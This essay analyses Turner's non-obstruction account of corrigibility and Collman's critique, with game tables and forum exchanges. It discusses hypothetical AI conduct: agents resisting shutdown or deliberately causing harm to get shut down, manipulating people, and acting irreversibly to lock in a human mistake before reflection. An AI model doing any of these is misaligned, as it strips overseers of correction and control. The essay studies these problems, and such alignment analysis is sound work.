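# Joe Collman's critique of non-obstruction and Alex Turner's formal account of corrigibility

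## Turner's proposal: why we want AI systems that can be corrected

In 2020, the alignment researcher Alex Turner proposed a condition on AI systems called non-obstruction. An AI is non-obstructive with respect to a set of goals if switching it on leaves people at least as able to achieve each of those goals as they would be with it off. Turner used the condition to explain corrigibility, an older idea in AI safety that roughly means an AI's readiness to let people correct it. He claimed that people who ask for corrigible AI mostly want AI that doesn't obstruct them. Joe Collman argued in 2021 that an AI that met the condition might have to preserve mistakes that humans would have made without it. The two disagree about whether non-obstruction is what people should want when they ask for an AI they can correct.

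Both texts are forum posts, and much of the argument took place in the comments. Turner posted *Non-Obstruction: A Simple Concept Motivating Corrigibility* on 21 November 2020, according to the index of GreaterWrong (2020), an alternative front end to the forum LessWrong.

### What corrigibility means

An AI that pursues a goal usually has a reason to keep that goal. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, spelled the reason out for an agent that maximises the expected value of some utility function U. U will normally score higher if the agent goes on maximising U, so the agent has an incentive to stop its programmers from giving it a different function, even if it knows perfectly well that they meant it to have the different one. They called an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction, and listed four things this includes at the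 least:

1. The agent tolerates, and preferably helps with, attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the breakage.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, including when it modifies itself or builds other agents.

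Even a simplified version of the problem turned out to be hard. Soares and colleagues tried giving an agent one utility function for normal running and another that rewards shutting down once someone presses a button. If the shutdown reward is too low, the agent will accept some loss to stop people from pressing the button. If it is too high, the agent will try to get the button pressed, perhaps by deliberately doing harm so that its programmers panic. They could balance the two rewards in a simple case but had no design that met all their requirements. Eight years later, Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, still knew of no algorithm that met all four requirements.

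Turner uses "corrigible" more narrowly. He calls an AI corrigible if it literally lets people modify its policy (its rule for what to do in each situation) and does not manipulate them. He requires both conditions because an AI that accepts corrections could still talk people into the ones it prefers, and an AI that doesn't manipulate people may still never give them the chance to correct it. The definition does not require an AI to repair shutdown buttons, keep successor agents in line, or behave well. Turner gives the example of an AI that does nothing except hurt one random person each day. It counts as corrigible because it never stops anyone from shutting it off.

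Turner therefore separates corrigibility from alignment, and he distinguishes two kinds of alignment. An AI is *intent aligned* if it honestly tries to work out what people want and bring it about. It is *impact aligned* if deploying it makes good things happen, whatever it was trying to do. Non-obstruction, like impact alignment, concerns what would happen in the world, so it also applies to a simple tool with no intentions or, as Turner remarks, to a hiring decision.

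### The on/off game

Turner's model is a two-player game tree. The human moves first and either turns the AI on or leaves it off. If the AI stays off, the human picks one of two outcomes, donuts or dogs. If the AI is on, it picks instead, and it can also reach a third outcome, pancakes, which the human cannot reach alone.

A goal in this model is a payoff function P, a rule that gives every final outcome a number. Turner supposes that the human has some true payoff function but that nobody can write it down, so he looks at many candidates at once. For this he uses a function he calls pol. It takes a goal and returns the way the human would act in pursuit of it: if P is "paint walls blue", pol(P) is the human's best plan for getting walls blue. Suppose the human follows pol(P) from some state of the game while the AI follows its own policy, π^AI. The payoff the human can then expect is the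 human's *attainable utility* (AU) for P, which Turner writes as V. His first definition says that an AI is non-obstructive with respect to a set of goals S if

$$\forall P \in S:\quad V_P^{\mathrm{pol}(P)}(\text{on} \mid \pi^{AI}) \;\geq\; V_P^{\mathrm{pol}(P)}(\text{off} \mid \pi^{AI}).$$

The inequality means that, for any goal in S, a human who had that goal and acted on it would do at least as well with the AI on as with it off. P appears twice on each side. The subscript P is the goal used to evaluate the outcome, and the P inside pol determines how the human behaves. The AI's policy does not take P as an input because the AI has no direct access to the human's goal.

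Turner gives no payoffs for his game, so the numbers here are only illustrative. The human might be Ann, Ben or Cal. Ann values pancakes at 10, donuts at 4 and dogs at 1. Ben values donuts at 10, pancakes at 3 and dogs at 2. Cal values dogs at 10, donuts at 2 and pancakes at 0. The table gives each person's attainable utility. Its last two columns add moves where the AI hands the choice back to the human, which Turner's tree doesn't include.

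| | AI off | AI picks pancakes | AI picks donuts | AI picks dogs | AI hands back donuts or dogs | AI hands back all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 4 | 10 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Ben | 10 | 3 | 10 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Cal | 10 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Whatever the AI picks, somebody would have done better to leave it off. Pancakes leave Ben 7 points worse off and Cal 10, donuts leave Cal 8 points worse off, and dogs leave Ann 3 points worse off and Ben 8. Turner's general version of the point shows that the particular numbers hardly matter. Pancakes obstruct every goal that ranks donuts or dogs strictly higher, donuts obstruct every goal that ranks dogs above donuts, and dogs obstruct every goal that ranks donuts above dogs. He concedes that the game is unfair to the AI, which can't avoid obstructing some goal. Once the AI is on, the outcome no longer depends on what the human wanted,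 only on whether the programmers happened to choose the right policy.

If the AI instead lets the human choose between the original two options, the column matches the "off" column exactly and nobody loses. If it also offers pancakes, Ann gains 6 points and the others' scores stay the same. The AI does not need to know which of the three it is dealing with, because the human's choice depends on their goal and the outcome depends on that choice. In Turner's account, one fixed AI policy can serve many different goals because it leaves humans some control over the future, which they use differently depending on what they want.

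### The landscape of attainable utility

For more than three goals, Turner draws a graph he calls the AU landscape. The goals lie along the horizontal axis, and the height of a line is the human's attainable utility (AU) for each goal. The green line is for the AI off and the red line is for the AI on. Each point shows how well the human would do at a goal if they had that goal, so no single future corresponds to either line. The vertical gap between the lines is the AI's impact on that goal.

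He draws the green line almost level because he thinks people can do a fair number of things without the AI if they try. (Collman starts his critique by disputing this, since he thinks the line is already full of spikes.) The best-known red line is that of the paperclip maximiser, a stock example of an AI that turns everything it can into paperclips. Its line shoots up at the goal "paperclips" and lies near zero everywhere else, so turning it on is very good for a human who wants paperclips and disastrous for nearly anyone else. Turner suspects that most policies that maximise a reward have this shape. To benefit from one, the designers would have to land the spike on a tiny target, which has to be the human's attainable utility and not the AI's.

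How bad a spike is also depends on pol. Turner notes that if humans were vastly more intelligent than the paperclip maximiser, switching it on might not matter much, because it could do little to stop them.

Another of Turner's graphs shows why the choice of the set S matters. It describes an AI that is especially good at helping people paint things blue, helps them gather resources for many other purposes, and blocks anyone who wants to torture. The red line is above the green one nearly everywhere but drops sharply at torture. The AI is therefore non-obstructive if S excludes torture and obstructive if S includes it. This seems like the right result, but it means someone has to decide what belongs in S.

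The same comparison gives Turner a scale of impact alignment. Write V(on) and V(off) for the two sides of the inequality, and hold pol fixed. With respect to a goal P, an AI's policy is

- *maximally impact aligned* if V(on) is as high as any AI policy could make it;
- *impact aligned* if V(on) > V(off);
- *non-obstructive* if V(on) ≥ V(off);
- *impact unaligned* if V(on) < V(off);
- *maximally impact unaligned* if V(on) is as low as any AI policy could make it.

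An AI that always picks donuts is non-obstructive for Ann without being impact aligned, since she gets 4 either way. One that always picks pancakes is maximally aligned with Ann and maximally unaligned with Cal. Non-obstruction is thus a weak form of alignment, and Turner is interested in having it across a wide range of goals at once. He connects it with power, which he defines as a human's average ability to achieve goals drawn from some distribution. If attainable utility doesn't fall for any goal in S, then no weighted average over S can fall either. A non-obstructive AI therefore takes no power from people, however likely they are to have each of those goals.

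### From an unknown goal to an AI that defers

Turner argues that even if engineers could align an AI perfectly with any objective they could write down, they could not align it with their own, because they do not know what it is. It therefore makes sense to build an AI that would be good for many goals they might turn out to have, or at least would not obstruct them. The obvious way to do this is to have the AI defer to people, accept their corrections and not interfere with their judgement. People are better placed than programmers to make the outcome fit the goal, because only they have the information about it.

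Turner therefore values correction as a means to non-obstruction. An AI that tries to be correctable is likely to succeed, and a correctable AI is likely to be non-obstructive over many goals. Such non-obstruction is a hedge against our uncertainty about which goal is the real one. He thinks research on limiting an AI's side effects, or on making it optimise less hard, also serves to keep the landscape free of spikes.

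In principle, an AI could actively help with many goals at once, rather than just stay out of the way. Turner describes a game in which the human announces a goal on every turn and the AI takes the best action for it, given what the human will do next. That AI would be maximally impact aligned with the vast majority of goals. In practice, he expects a trade-off between how strongly an AI helps with one goal and how many goals it avoids obstructing.

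If correction is only a means, an AI should be able to be corrigible without being non-obstructive, or the reverse. Turner holds that "satisfactory" corrigibility with respect to S generally implies non-obstruction with respect to S. If merely turning the AI on deprives people of much of what they wanted, it was not corrigible enough. His one exception is an AI so fast that nobody can correct it in time, although it has no inclination to resist or manipulate anyone. The implication depends heavily on the word "satisfactory". Turner's own example of an AI that hurts a person every day is corrigible by his definition, yet a human who wants nobody hurt does worse by switching it on, even if it runs for only a day. Turner doesn't discuss this objection. He could reply that such an AI isn't corrigible *enough*, but then the implication holds partly because he has built non-obstruction into the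 standard for "enough".

Non-obstruction does not imply corrigibility. Turner imagines an AI that hides, replaces the little energy it uses, and destroys itself once people have built a friendly AI. People can't correct this AI, but it leaves no one worse off. He also imagines an AI that greatly increases people's ability to achieve almost anything and then lets them decide their future, though they can't modify it. Calling that AI "incorrigible" would be literally accurate, but he thinks it would be odd. He would still build an AI that people can modify, to be safe, because it is hard to know in advance that an AI will have such a benign effect on what people can achieve.

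Non-obstruction needs no separate clause for manipulation, the second half of Turner's definition of corrigibility. If someone asks an AI for help choosing shoes and ends up with blue ones whatever preferences they started with, the AI has probably manipulated them. It has also obstructed nearly every preference about shoes they could have had. The inequality therefore rules out the harm without requiring a definition of manipulation, which Turner finds hard to make precise. He was preparing a formal measure of corrigibility, and he credits Michael Dennis with the question of whether some form of corrigibility could be derived from non-obstruction across many environments.

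### The limits Turner sets

Turner presents all this as description. He does not propose that engineers program the inequality into an AI, or that the AI model the human and check its plans against it. Nobody can work out pol, because that would require knowing how people would behave if they had different goals. He still keeps pol in the definition, because an account of corrigibility that ignored how capable humans are would be plainly wrong. He also says it is unrealistic to assume that a human has a payoff function at all, and without that assumption the condition may stop making sense.

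Several smaller provisos matter later in the dispute. The inequality can allow a small loss ε on each goal, so that V(on) ≥ V(off) − ε, which rules out trivial counterexamples. Attainable utility covers some reasonable period, such as a year, before another powerful AI changes the world again. Strictly, the condition should hold at every later point in the game while the AI is on, not only at the start. S should also exclude silly goals, since turning on any AI obstructs the goal that nobody ever activate one.

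He also mentions two awkward cases. A friendly AI counts as obstructive if switching it on sets off a nuclear bomb through some chain of accidents. And if a hostile AI is about to kill everyone anyway, an AI that kills everyone first counts as non-obstructive, because people lose nothing compared with leaving it off. Turner answers that the definition concerns effects, not intentions. That seems a fair reply to the first case. The second is more worrying because the verdict depends entirely on how bad things would have been without the AI.

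### Shah's objection

Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who ran the weekly Alignment Newsletter, summarised Turner's post there and partly agreed with it. He wrote that non-obstruction is a useful aim if the danger comes from AI systems that maximise the wrong reward function. He did not much like that picture of the danger, but acknowledged that his view was probably a minority one.

Collman went further in the comments on Turner's post, arguing that corrigibility gives people more than non-obstruction. Turner replied that this depends on what "corrigibility" means. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, uses the word for something broader, which Turner considers the same as intent alignment. Turner and Collman agreed that intent alignment is stronger than non-obstruction. Turner maintained that corrigibility in his own sense yields non-obstruction at best, and not even that if the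 AI is very fast.

Shah granted the point about speed, but answered that if the AI is slow enough, people can keep correcting it until it is better aligned with them, and then it actively helps. He pointed to *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), in which Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell study a world with many attributes that people value and a limited resource for improving them. An AI that maximises a proxy listing only some of the attributes will drive all the others to their minimum by shifting their resources to the listed ones. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then let the human replace the proxy at regular intervals or switch the AI off. If the AI changes as little as it can for each gain in the proxy, the human can always make a small gain in the proxy a real gain by listing the attributes that currently respond most to extra resources. This is guaranteed only for small changes,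 so the human has to replace the proxy often enough. If the AI also holds every unlisted attribute constant, and the human lists both the most and the least responsive attributes, the process converges on the best possible outcome.

This is more than the absence of harm, and it counts against Turner's "at best". But it is a result about what a human *could* do, since, as Shah noted in brackets, the guarantee holds for some human strategy. Turner's inequality uses pol, the strategy the human would actually follow, and someone who keeps choosing poor proxies may gain nothing from an AI that is slow and perfectly correctable. Turner's last reply is consistent with that difference. He accepted that corrigibility, slowness, some assumptions about the environment and a further ingredient he left as "???" would together imply non-obstruction, and maybe even a weak form of impact alignment. He said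 the missing ingredient might depend on how intelligent the human is and which goals are in S, and he wanted to think hard about it before relying on the implication in cases that matter. Shah agreed with all of this.

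## Collman's objection: the AI may have to preserve our mistakes

Turner's inequality compares what people can achieve with the AI on and with it off. Collman's 2021 reply is mostly about the "off" side. If people would make a serious mistake without the AI, the results of that mistake become the standard the AI has to meet, and those results may be extremely good for a few goals.

He makes four claims:

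1. Non-obstruction is useful if the AU landscape is flat without the AI.
2. Without the AI, the landscape is probably spiky.
3. A non-obstructive AI preserves the top of any spike inside S, because it can't make any goal in S worse off.
4. Preserving the spikes is better than nothing, but people can and should do better.

Collman thought Turner had made a good case for non-obstruction on a flat landscape, but he was much less sure of his own argument. He opened by warning that "either I'm confused, or non-obstruction isn't what I want", and found it odd that so many smart people seemed to have missed the problem. He admitted that an outsider should think it more likely that he was confused.

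### Why the landscape may already be spiky

Collman's argument for spikes starts from the usual fear about AI, that people will become very powerful optimisers, able to steer the world towards whatever they aim at, and will then aim at the wrong target or miss the right one. If humanity were going to stay equally poor at pursuing every goal, there would be little to worry about. He thinks humanity will become this powerful on almost all paths unless disaster comes first. Leaving one AI off doesn't change this, because people can build others.

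Each point on the "off" line assumes that people have that goal and pursue it. So the line can be much higher at one goal than at its neighbours only if people with the neighbouring goals try to achieve them and get a different outcome.

Collman explains how this could happen using a set of goals U inside S and a smaller set T inside U. Whichever goal in U people actually have, they come to believe that it lies in T. They therefore optimise for T and overlook things that matter for the other goals in U. This makes the outcome better for the goals in T than a broader effort would have, and worse for the other goals.

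The oversight can be small. Suppose people leave something out when they describe what they want. Almost every goal in T values it without requiring it, but one goal in T doesn't value it at all. People may then optimise hard for that one goal, sacrifice the missing thing, and discover later that they wanted it. This is much like the mistake of using an incomplete proxy in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, except that people make it without the AI whose effects Turner wants to judge.

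Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, asked why people would get some goals more wrong than others. If all the goals in S are about equally hard to specify, each might have its own spike, and the line would be flat. Collman answered that this would take a remarkable coincidence. People would have to aim at goal A, hit B and get 70% of the ideal value for A, then aim at B, hit C and again get 70%, and so on across the whole set. He expected the number and severity of the mistakes to vary with the goal. This seems right, and even small spikes would be enough for his objection, which requires only that one goal in S does slightly better by default than under the plan that is best for the others.

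Another way out would be to compare the AI with a world where nobody ever builds a powerful optimiser for any goal in S. Collman doubted that anyone could define such a world cleanly, since even biologically improved and better-connected humans might become powerful optimisers. He also thought the problem would come back. An AI, X, that met this easier standard could let someone build Y, an AI that serves a narrow part of S, because the result would still be better than a world without optimisers. Once Y had done things that humans couldn't reverse, Collman argued, X would have to enforce Y's choices or shut down, even if X could undo them.

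Spikes outside S do not cause this problem. If S leaves out the goal of making paperclips, a non-obstructive AI need not preserve a default outcome full of them. But if all the default spikes lie outside S, the goals inside S do badly without the AI, so the condition is very easy to meet. Collman thought it would probably rule out only "hell-worlds", futures even worse than the default. His main objection is about spikes inside S, at goals that people might turn out to have.

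### How an AI could lock in a mistake

Collman gives the example of "the 80s hairstyle enthusiast's utopia". People accidentally create an AI that optimises the world for this utopia, regardless of what they really want, perhaps by releasing the AI too early. They later regret it and can't go back. A long period of reflection would have let them discover what they wanted, but the best possible 80s utopia may require an early start.

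The numbers below are illustrative and not Collman's. They show attainable utility for the 80s goal and two other goals people might have.

| | 80s hairstyles | Scientific discovery | Wild nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI off: people rush into the 80s utopia | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| AI on: it locks in a milder 80s utopia | 100 | 30 | 30 |
| AI on: people take time to reflect | 99 | 90 | 90 |

Collman's graph has a green line for the default, a red line for what the AI locks in, and a blue line for what people would prefer. Reflection adds 80 points to each of the last two goals and takes one point from the 80s goal. Turner's inequality allows the lock-in because nobody loses anything, but it forbids reflection because of that one-point loss. Collman and Turner later agreed that the condition should tolerate a small loss, which would allow reflection.

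The problem is worse because Turner wants the inequality to hold the whole time the AI is running, not only when someone decides whether to turn it on. People might start towards the 80s utopia with the AI on, learn something from it and realise that they may be making a mistake. If they switched the AI off at that point, they would stop and reflect, and the other two goals would get 90. An AI that kept pushing them towards that utopia would obstruct both of those goals, so it has to let them stop.

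Yet if the AI's policy was bound to cause this change of mind, the 80s goal would never have got its 100 points. Even people who really wanted the 80s utopia would have stopped to reflect, because they couldn't yet tell that they really wanted it. So the policy already failed the condition on the first day.

The AI can avoid both failures by doing something irreversible while people are still heading for the 80s utopia, so that they never reach the point of changing course. Just before it acts, switching it off would still lead to 100, 10 and 10, so an outcome of 100, 30 and 30 passes. Afterwards, switching it off doesn't help because people can no longer get the better outcome. People would therefore never do better at any of the three goals with the AI off. Collman points out that the AI would act early because it knew that people would come to prefer the blue line.

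The condition does not always require such drastic action. An idle AI also satisfies it, since people then make the mistake by themselves, just as they would if the AI were off. An AI that found a plan worth 100, 90 and 90 could carry that out instead. Collman's wording allows for these cases, since he says that the AI must preserve the spike and that this *may* include irreversible steps. The AI has reason to act early when its presence would otherwise lead people to reconsider. This conclusion is narrower than the claim that every non-obstructive AI would lock in our mistakes, but it is still strange, because an AI from which people would learn a lot has more reason to act before they learn it.

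Collman accepts that the red line is better than the green one, but he argues that an AI that deliberately closes off the blue line is not non-obstructive in any everyday sense. More generally, he objects to requiring every change to be a *Pareto improvement*, one that makes things better for at least one goal and worse for none. An AI following this rule would prefer a change of (+1, 0, 0, ..., 0) to one of (−1, +10, +10, ..., +10). He thinks giving an AI this preference is "asking for trouble" for almost any baseline.

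Collman later added a correction to his graph. The graph shows a single spike affecting the whole of S, which he wrote "isn't at all likely". He expected many much narrower spikes, each over a small subset of S. The three goals in the table would then be one small group among many. Any one mistake would do less damage, but the AI would have to preserve the top of every spike. The correction makes the objection easier to believe, because it requires only that people sometimes confuse similar goals and act before they've sorted them out, not that every human project ends in an 80s utopia. Collman thought this confusion would happen somewhere in S unless people had already solved the alignment problem very well by other means.

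### Information that would cost one goal a little

The conflict can arise without an irreversible act. Collman also describes two goals, P and Q, that currently look the same to us. People with either goal therefore do the same thing, at least for a long time and perhaps with permanent effects. Their actions are great for Q but only 40% as good for P. An AI knows of another plan that would be 99% as good for Q and much better for P.

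Anyone unsure which goal they had would want to hear about this plan. Collman doesn't say how good it is for P, but suppose it raises P from 40 to 90 and lowers Q from 100 to 99. If p is the probability that P is the real goal, switching plans is worthwhile on average when

$$50p > 1 - p,$$

which means whenever p is more than 1/51, or about 2%. People would have to be almost certain that they wanted Q before they preferred to stay with the old plan.

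The AI still can't tell them the news if it expects them to act sensibly on it. People whose real goal is Q would switch to the new plan as a precaution, and their attainable utility would fall from 100 to 99. Under Turner's inequality, that is obstruction, even though those people would have chosen the precaution themselves, knowing it might leave them worse off. The AI can't avoid this by telling only the people whose real goal is P, because neither the AI nor the people themselves can tell who they are.

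Collman concluded that non-obstruction misses some of the important benefits of corrigibility. It is less clear whether a literally corrigible AI would do better. Turner's definition allows the AI to describe the better plan but doesn't require it to do so unprompted. If it stays silent and people don't know what to ask, they may go on with the old plan even though the AI is willing to accept corrections. Soares and colleagues' broader list wouldn't settle the matter, since it doesn't cover telling people that they may have misunderstood their own goals.

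The ban on manipulation makes more difference in the 80s case. An AI that keeps people on course for the 80s utopia, whatever their goals, is much like the one that steers every shopper to blue shoes. Turner expected his inequality to detect that sort of manipulation, but it fails to here because people would have made the same mistake without the AI. An AI that met Turner's definition of corrigibility could not steer people in this way, though it might still let them make the mistake.

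The example also weakens Turner's claim that satisfactory corrigibility implies non-obstruction. An AI that honestly explains the better plan and lets people accept or reject it looks corrigible by any normal standard, yet it obstructs Q by one point. Turner's stated exception, an AI too fast for people to correct, doesn't cover this case, because the example works no matter how slowly the AI acts. The implication would hold here only if non-obstruction allowed small losses.

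### Maximising a total instead

In his original post, Collman suggested that if S is well chosen, it would be better to maximise an integral over it. In Turner's notation, the AI's policy would make this total as large as possible:

$$\int_S V_P^{\mathrm{pol}(P)}(\text{on} \mid \pi^{AI})\, dP.$$

For a short list of goals, the integral is a sum. In the 80s example, leaving the AI off scores 120, the lock-in scores 160 and reflection scores 279. The AI would therefore give people time to reflect, and in the other example it would tell them about the better plan. Collman presumed this approach wouldn't be new to anyone and wasn't sure it was always desirable, but he thought it was better than non-obstruction.

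To compute the total, someone has to decide how much each goal in S counts and how to compare a point of scientific discovery with a point of wild nature. Turner's inequality avoids both choices. Multiplying one goal's payoffs by ten gives that goal ten times the influence on the total, but it doesn't change whether Turner's inequality holds, because it scales both sides equally. An outcome can also have a higher total while completely failing one goal. Payoffs of 0, 100 and 100 add up to 200, which beats the lock-in even though people who really wanted the 80s utopia would get nothing.

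Collman later withdrew the suggestion, writing in a note added to the post that it "misses the point" because "it looks nothing like corrigibility". He didn't elaborate, but one reason may be that an AI maximising a total over S has a fixed objective, and therefore the incentive to resist correction that Soares and colleagues described. It would often leave people in charge, because it can learn about their goals from their choices. But if it expected people to use their control badly enough to lower the total, it would have a reason to take that control away.

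## Where Turner and Collman disagree, and what they settled

In the comments on Collman's post, Turner responded to its four claims. He agreed that non-obstruction preserves the tops of spikes inside S, give or take a small margin, and that people can and should do better than that. He rejected the claim that the landscape is probably spiky without the AI, but said his view of non-obstruction didn't depend on this point.

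Turner could concede this much because he never meant the condition to pick out the best AI. In his view, the AU landscape gives a partial order of AI designs. One design ranks above another if people do at least as well with it at every goal and better at some. Many pairs have no ranking. In the illustrative 80s table, reflection is better for two goals and the lock-in for one, so neither ranks above the other. Non-obstruction only requires a design to rank at least as high as a baseline. Turner thought a design could beat the baseline in many ways, and that one of the simplest was to give people more power to do whatever they want.

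### How well people pursue their goals

Turner suspected that Collman had misread the graph. Collman had told Shimi that it would take a miracle for a lot of spikes to add up to a flat landscape. Turner replied that the graph involves no adding or averaging, because each point on the line is a separate case in which people try their hardest to achieve a different goal. On this reading, Collman's graph implies that people end up building an 80s-hairstyle maximiser whatever they value, which Turner found a little weird.

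In his answer to Shimi, Collman admitted that "spikes" was the wrong word, but he did mean the weird implication. His graph assumes that people release the 80s AI by mistake whichever goal in S they have, though he thought this would more likely happen for only a smaller group of goals. He did not accept that people who try their hardest will succeed, and he saw this as the crux: "We can 'do our best' and still screw up catastrophically."

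Turner expected a fairly level line because of the strategy-stealing assumption. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Paul Christiano imagines that humans control 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1%. If the humans split into 99 groups, each as good at gathering influence as the AI, no group should fall behind the AI, so humans should keep 99% of the total. For this to work, any strategy the AI could use to influence the long-run future must have a counterpart that gives a human group of similar size a similar amount of *flexible* influence, which people can decide how to use later. This is easy with money, because an aligned AI can copy an unaligned one exactly, except that the money goes into a different bank account.

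Turner didn't explain how this would make the landscape level. He presumably meant that money, knowledge and allies help with nearly every goal, so people with different goals can follow much the same plan and do about equally well.

The assumption gives him only limited support. Christiano lists eleven ways it could fail and thinks the most important is a failure to align AI. If smart AIs inevitably wanted to fill the universe with paperclips, building one would be a good strategy for someone who wanted paperclips, and nobody else could copy it. That would be the sort of spike Collman fears. In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai added that people make many mistakes an ideal strategist wouldn't, and may not understand a rival's subtle strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano replied that he was especially worried about people handing over what they own to an unaligned AI that "seemed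 like a good idea at the time", and thought this probably belonged on his list. Handing over control this way is very close to the mistake in Collman's 80s example.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith later argued in a talk that the assumption could fail even after people have solved the technical alignment problem. Values such as beauty or the prevention of suffering might lose out to "locust-like" values that maximise growth and power for their own sake. This would make the landscape uneven even if everyone knew what they wanted. But if S leaves out the locust-like goals, a non-obstructive AI need not preserve their spike.

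Turner also gave an example of an AI that gives people a lot of money and shuts off, which helps them whether their goal is P or its opposite, −P. Collman imagined that the people pursuing −P were using software with a hidden absolute-value function, which made them pursue P by accident. The money would then make things worse for them. The AI could tell everyone to wait while they fixed the bug, but strict non-obstruction forbids this if the delay makes things at all worse for people who want P. Turner replied that he hadn't claimed money would help every conceivable human. Collman accepted that he had missed the point of the example, and thought a generous margin would probably deal with the bug.

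Collman's more general argument is a dilemma about pol. Suppose the definition assumes that people pursue every goal well. An AI could then satisfy it by making people do well if they act almost perfectly and terribly if they don't. As an invented example, suppose real people would get 40 with the AI off, and the ideal people in the definition would get 60. With the AI on, the ideal people get 61 and the real people get 0. The AI passes because the definition compares only the ideal people's scores. Collman described such an AI as free to put us on a knife-edge between chasms and "blame" us for falling. If pol instead describes people as they really are, the guarantee applies to them, but their mistakes vary from goal to goal, which brings back the spikes.

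Turner's definition already describes people as they are, so the knife-edge AI is obstructive under it. He told Collman that pol is "pretty reasonable" in the real world for the goals that matter, and that if it were hopeless, a literally corrigible AI wouldn't lead to good outcomes either. Collman answered that an AI could improve a poor pol by giving people information, which non-obstruction sometimes forbids, as in the case of P and Q. His answer holds even if pol is quite good, because the strict inequality can forbid a good plan over a single point, and Turner had said only that the landscape wouldn't be "overwhelmingly spiky".

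In his original post, Turner asks whether someone could prove that an AI is very likely to be non-obstructive, given conservative assumptions about how smart pol is. It isn't obvious which assumptions are conservative, because assuming that people are less capable lowers their score both with the AI on, which makes the condition harder to meet, and with the AI off, which makes it easier. Carey and Everitt later made one assumption about the human explicit. They call it vigilance, and it means that the human asks for shutdown whenever letting the AI continue would be worse.

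### A baseline where people know what the AI knows

In the comments on his own post, Collman suggested a repair during his exchange with Turner. For each goal, the AI would have to do at least as well as people would with the AI off *if they had all the AI's knowledge*. He wanted to remove the AI's incentive to avoid "obstructing" people by hiding information that would change their minds. The repair works for P and Q. People who knew about the better plan would adopt it as a precaution, so the baseline for Q would fall from 100 to 99, and the AI could tell them about the plan without obstructing anyone.

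Collman gave up the idea in a reply to another commenter, who had suggested a similar one, that people could tell the AI as soon as it starts that their goals aren't on a spike. Collman replied that people would really be claiming to be competent enough never to optimise for a narrow set of goals while wrongly believing that it includes their own. An AI that believed them would be assuming an unrealistically good pol, and its actions could have arbitrarily bad consequences for people who fell short. He thought his own repair had the same fault. Both suggestions would be safe only if they were true of people, and he considered even "we know everything you know" a high bar.

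Whether the repair fails in this way depends on where the imaginary well-informed people appear in the inequality. If they appear on both sides, Collman is right, because the condition doesn't protect anyone who knows less. If they appear only on the "off" side, the guarantee still holds and is very strong, since real people with the AI on must do at least as well as the well-informed people would without it. But any AI may be unable to meet that condition. Even if it tells real people everything it knows, they may not understand it or act on it as well as the well-informed people would.

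### Do people know which goal they have?

An ambiguity in pol explains some of their disagreement, though neither Turner nor Collman dwelt on it. Pol takes a goal as its input, so it seems to describe someone who knows the goal. But Turner wants non-obstruction because people don't know their goal.

If pol(P) describes people who know that they want P, then nobody pursues the 80s utopia because they mistakenly believe they want it. They may still reach it by accident, as with the absolute-value bug, but one large source of spikes disappears. The inequality then protects people who know what they want, but it's unclear what it guarantees for people who are still finding out. If pol(P) describes people who want P without realising it, the condition covers the people Turner is worried about, but it also includes their confusion, since people who really want P may spend years doing what suits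 Q.

A commenter on Collman's post suggested using pol in reverse, to go from what people do to the set of goals that would make them do it. When two goals lead to the same behaviour, the AI can't tell from that behaviour which one people have, so it has to avoid making things worse under either goal.

Turner could reply that people often recognise what they want without being able to write it down. Ann can choose pancakes from a menu even if she could never state her payoff function. This reply fits his description of information about the goal as private to the human. It is convincing for a choice of breakfast, but less so for the long-term future of humanity, where people might need to reflect for a long time before they could recognise the right choice.

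### Which world to compare with

Shimi noticed that Turner and Collman were imagining different worlds. Turner seemed to imagine a world without AI, while Collman imagined one without this particular AI, in which people might still build others. Shimi found Collman's version more realistic if there are many powerful actors.

Turner thought there was a stronger objection to his baseline than Collman's. Suppose that if people never turn on one AI, they turn on a second one that destroys the world whatever their goals are. The "off" line is then so low that almost anything the first AI does counts as non-obstructive. Turner accepted this but called it a silly baseline for conceptual analysis. He had given a similar answer to a commenter on his original post, who pointed out that people whose AI failed to start might reboot it, which would make the "on" and "off" lines almost identical. He told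 the commenter that "off" should mean what the designers could reasonably achieve on their own, and suggested limiting the comparison to a month.

In his reply to Collman, Turner added an example of what happens when the baseline keeps moving. People turn on an AI that maximises clicks on adverts, and everyone becomes a little less able to achieve most of their goals. They turn on many more, one after another. The last one doesn't make things dramatically worse, but by then things are already bad. Finally, they turn on a weak but aligned AI that barely helps. To use invented numbers, attainable utility for a typical goal might fall from 100 to 60 before the aligned AI raises it to 62. The aligned AI is non-obstructive compared with leaving it off, even though people have lost much of their control over the future. Turner concluded that the comparison should be with "the baseline state of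 affairs", such as the early 21st century, a point he said he hadn't made in his original post.

Collman had told Shimi that the world with "this system off" was at least conceptually simple, unlike a world without powerful optimisers. He thought that if the aim is to beat some moderate, flat baseline, it is better to say so directly than to look for a "convoluted counterfactual" that happens to be flat.

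The early 21st century comes close to that, but the comparison also needs a time limit. What people could achieve from, say, 2020 depends on what they might have built afterwards, including powerful AI, so the baseline stays flat only if the comparison stops before they build that AI.

A fixed date also changes what the condition measures. The weakly helpful AI in the example scores 62 against a baseline of 100, so it now counts as obstructive, although turning it off would leave people worse off. The opposite error can occur if people's abilities improve. Suppose they rise from 100 to 300 without the AI, which then cuts them back to 120. The AI counts as non-obstructive because 120 is above the early 21st-century baseline, although it has destroyed most of what people have gained since then. Measuring how much an AI has changed things requires comparing the world with and without it. The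 fixed date is better for tracking how much control people have lost to many systems together, which was Turner's purpose in the advert example.

### Is non-obstruction a rule?

Turner was puzzled that Collman kept finding plans the inequality would forbid. He had offered non-obstruction as a conceptual frame for understanding why people want corrigibility, not as a rule for an AI to follow. He compared it to Kepler's laws, which are not an approach for going to the moon. He didn't see what silly trade-offs by an imaginary combination of AI and human could show about real AI systems. Collman answered that non-obstruction "must be a constraint of some kind", and that it rules out things people want, such as the information about P and Q.

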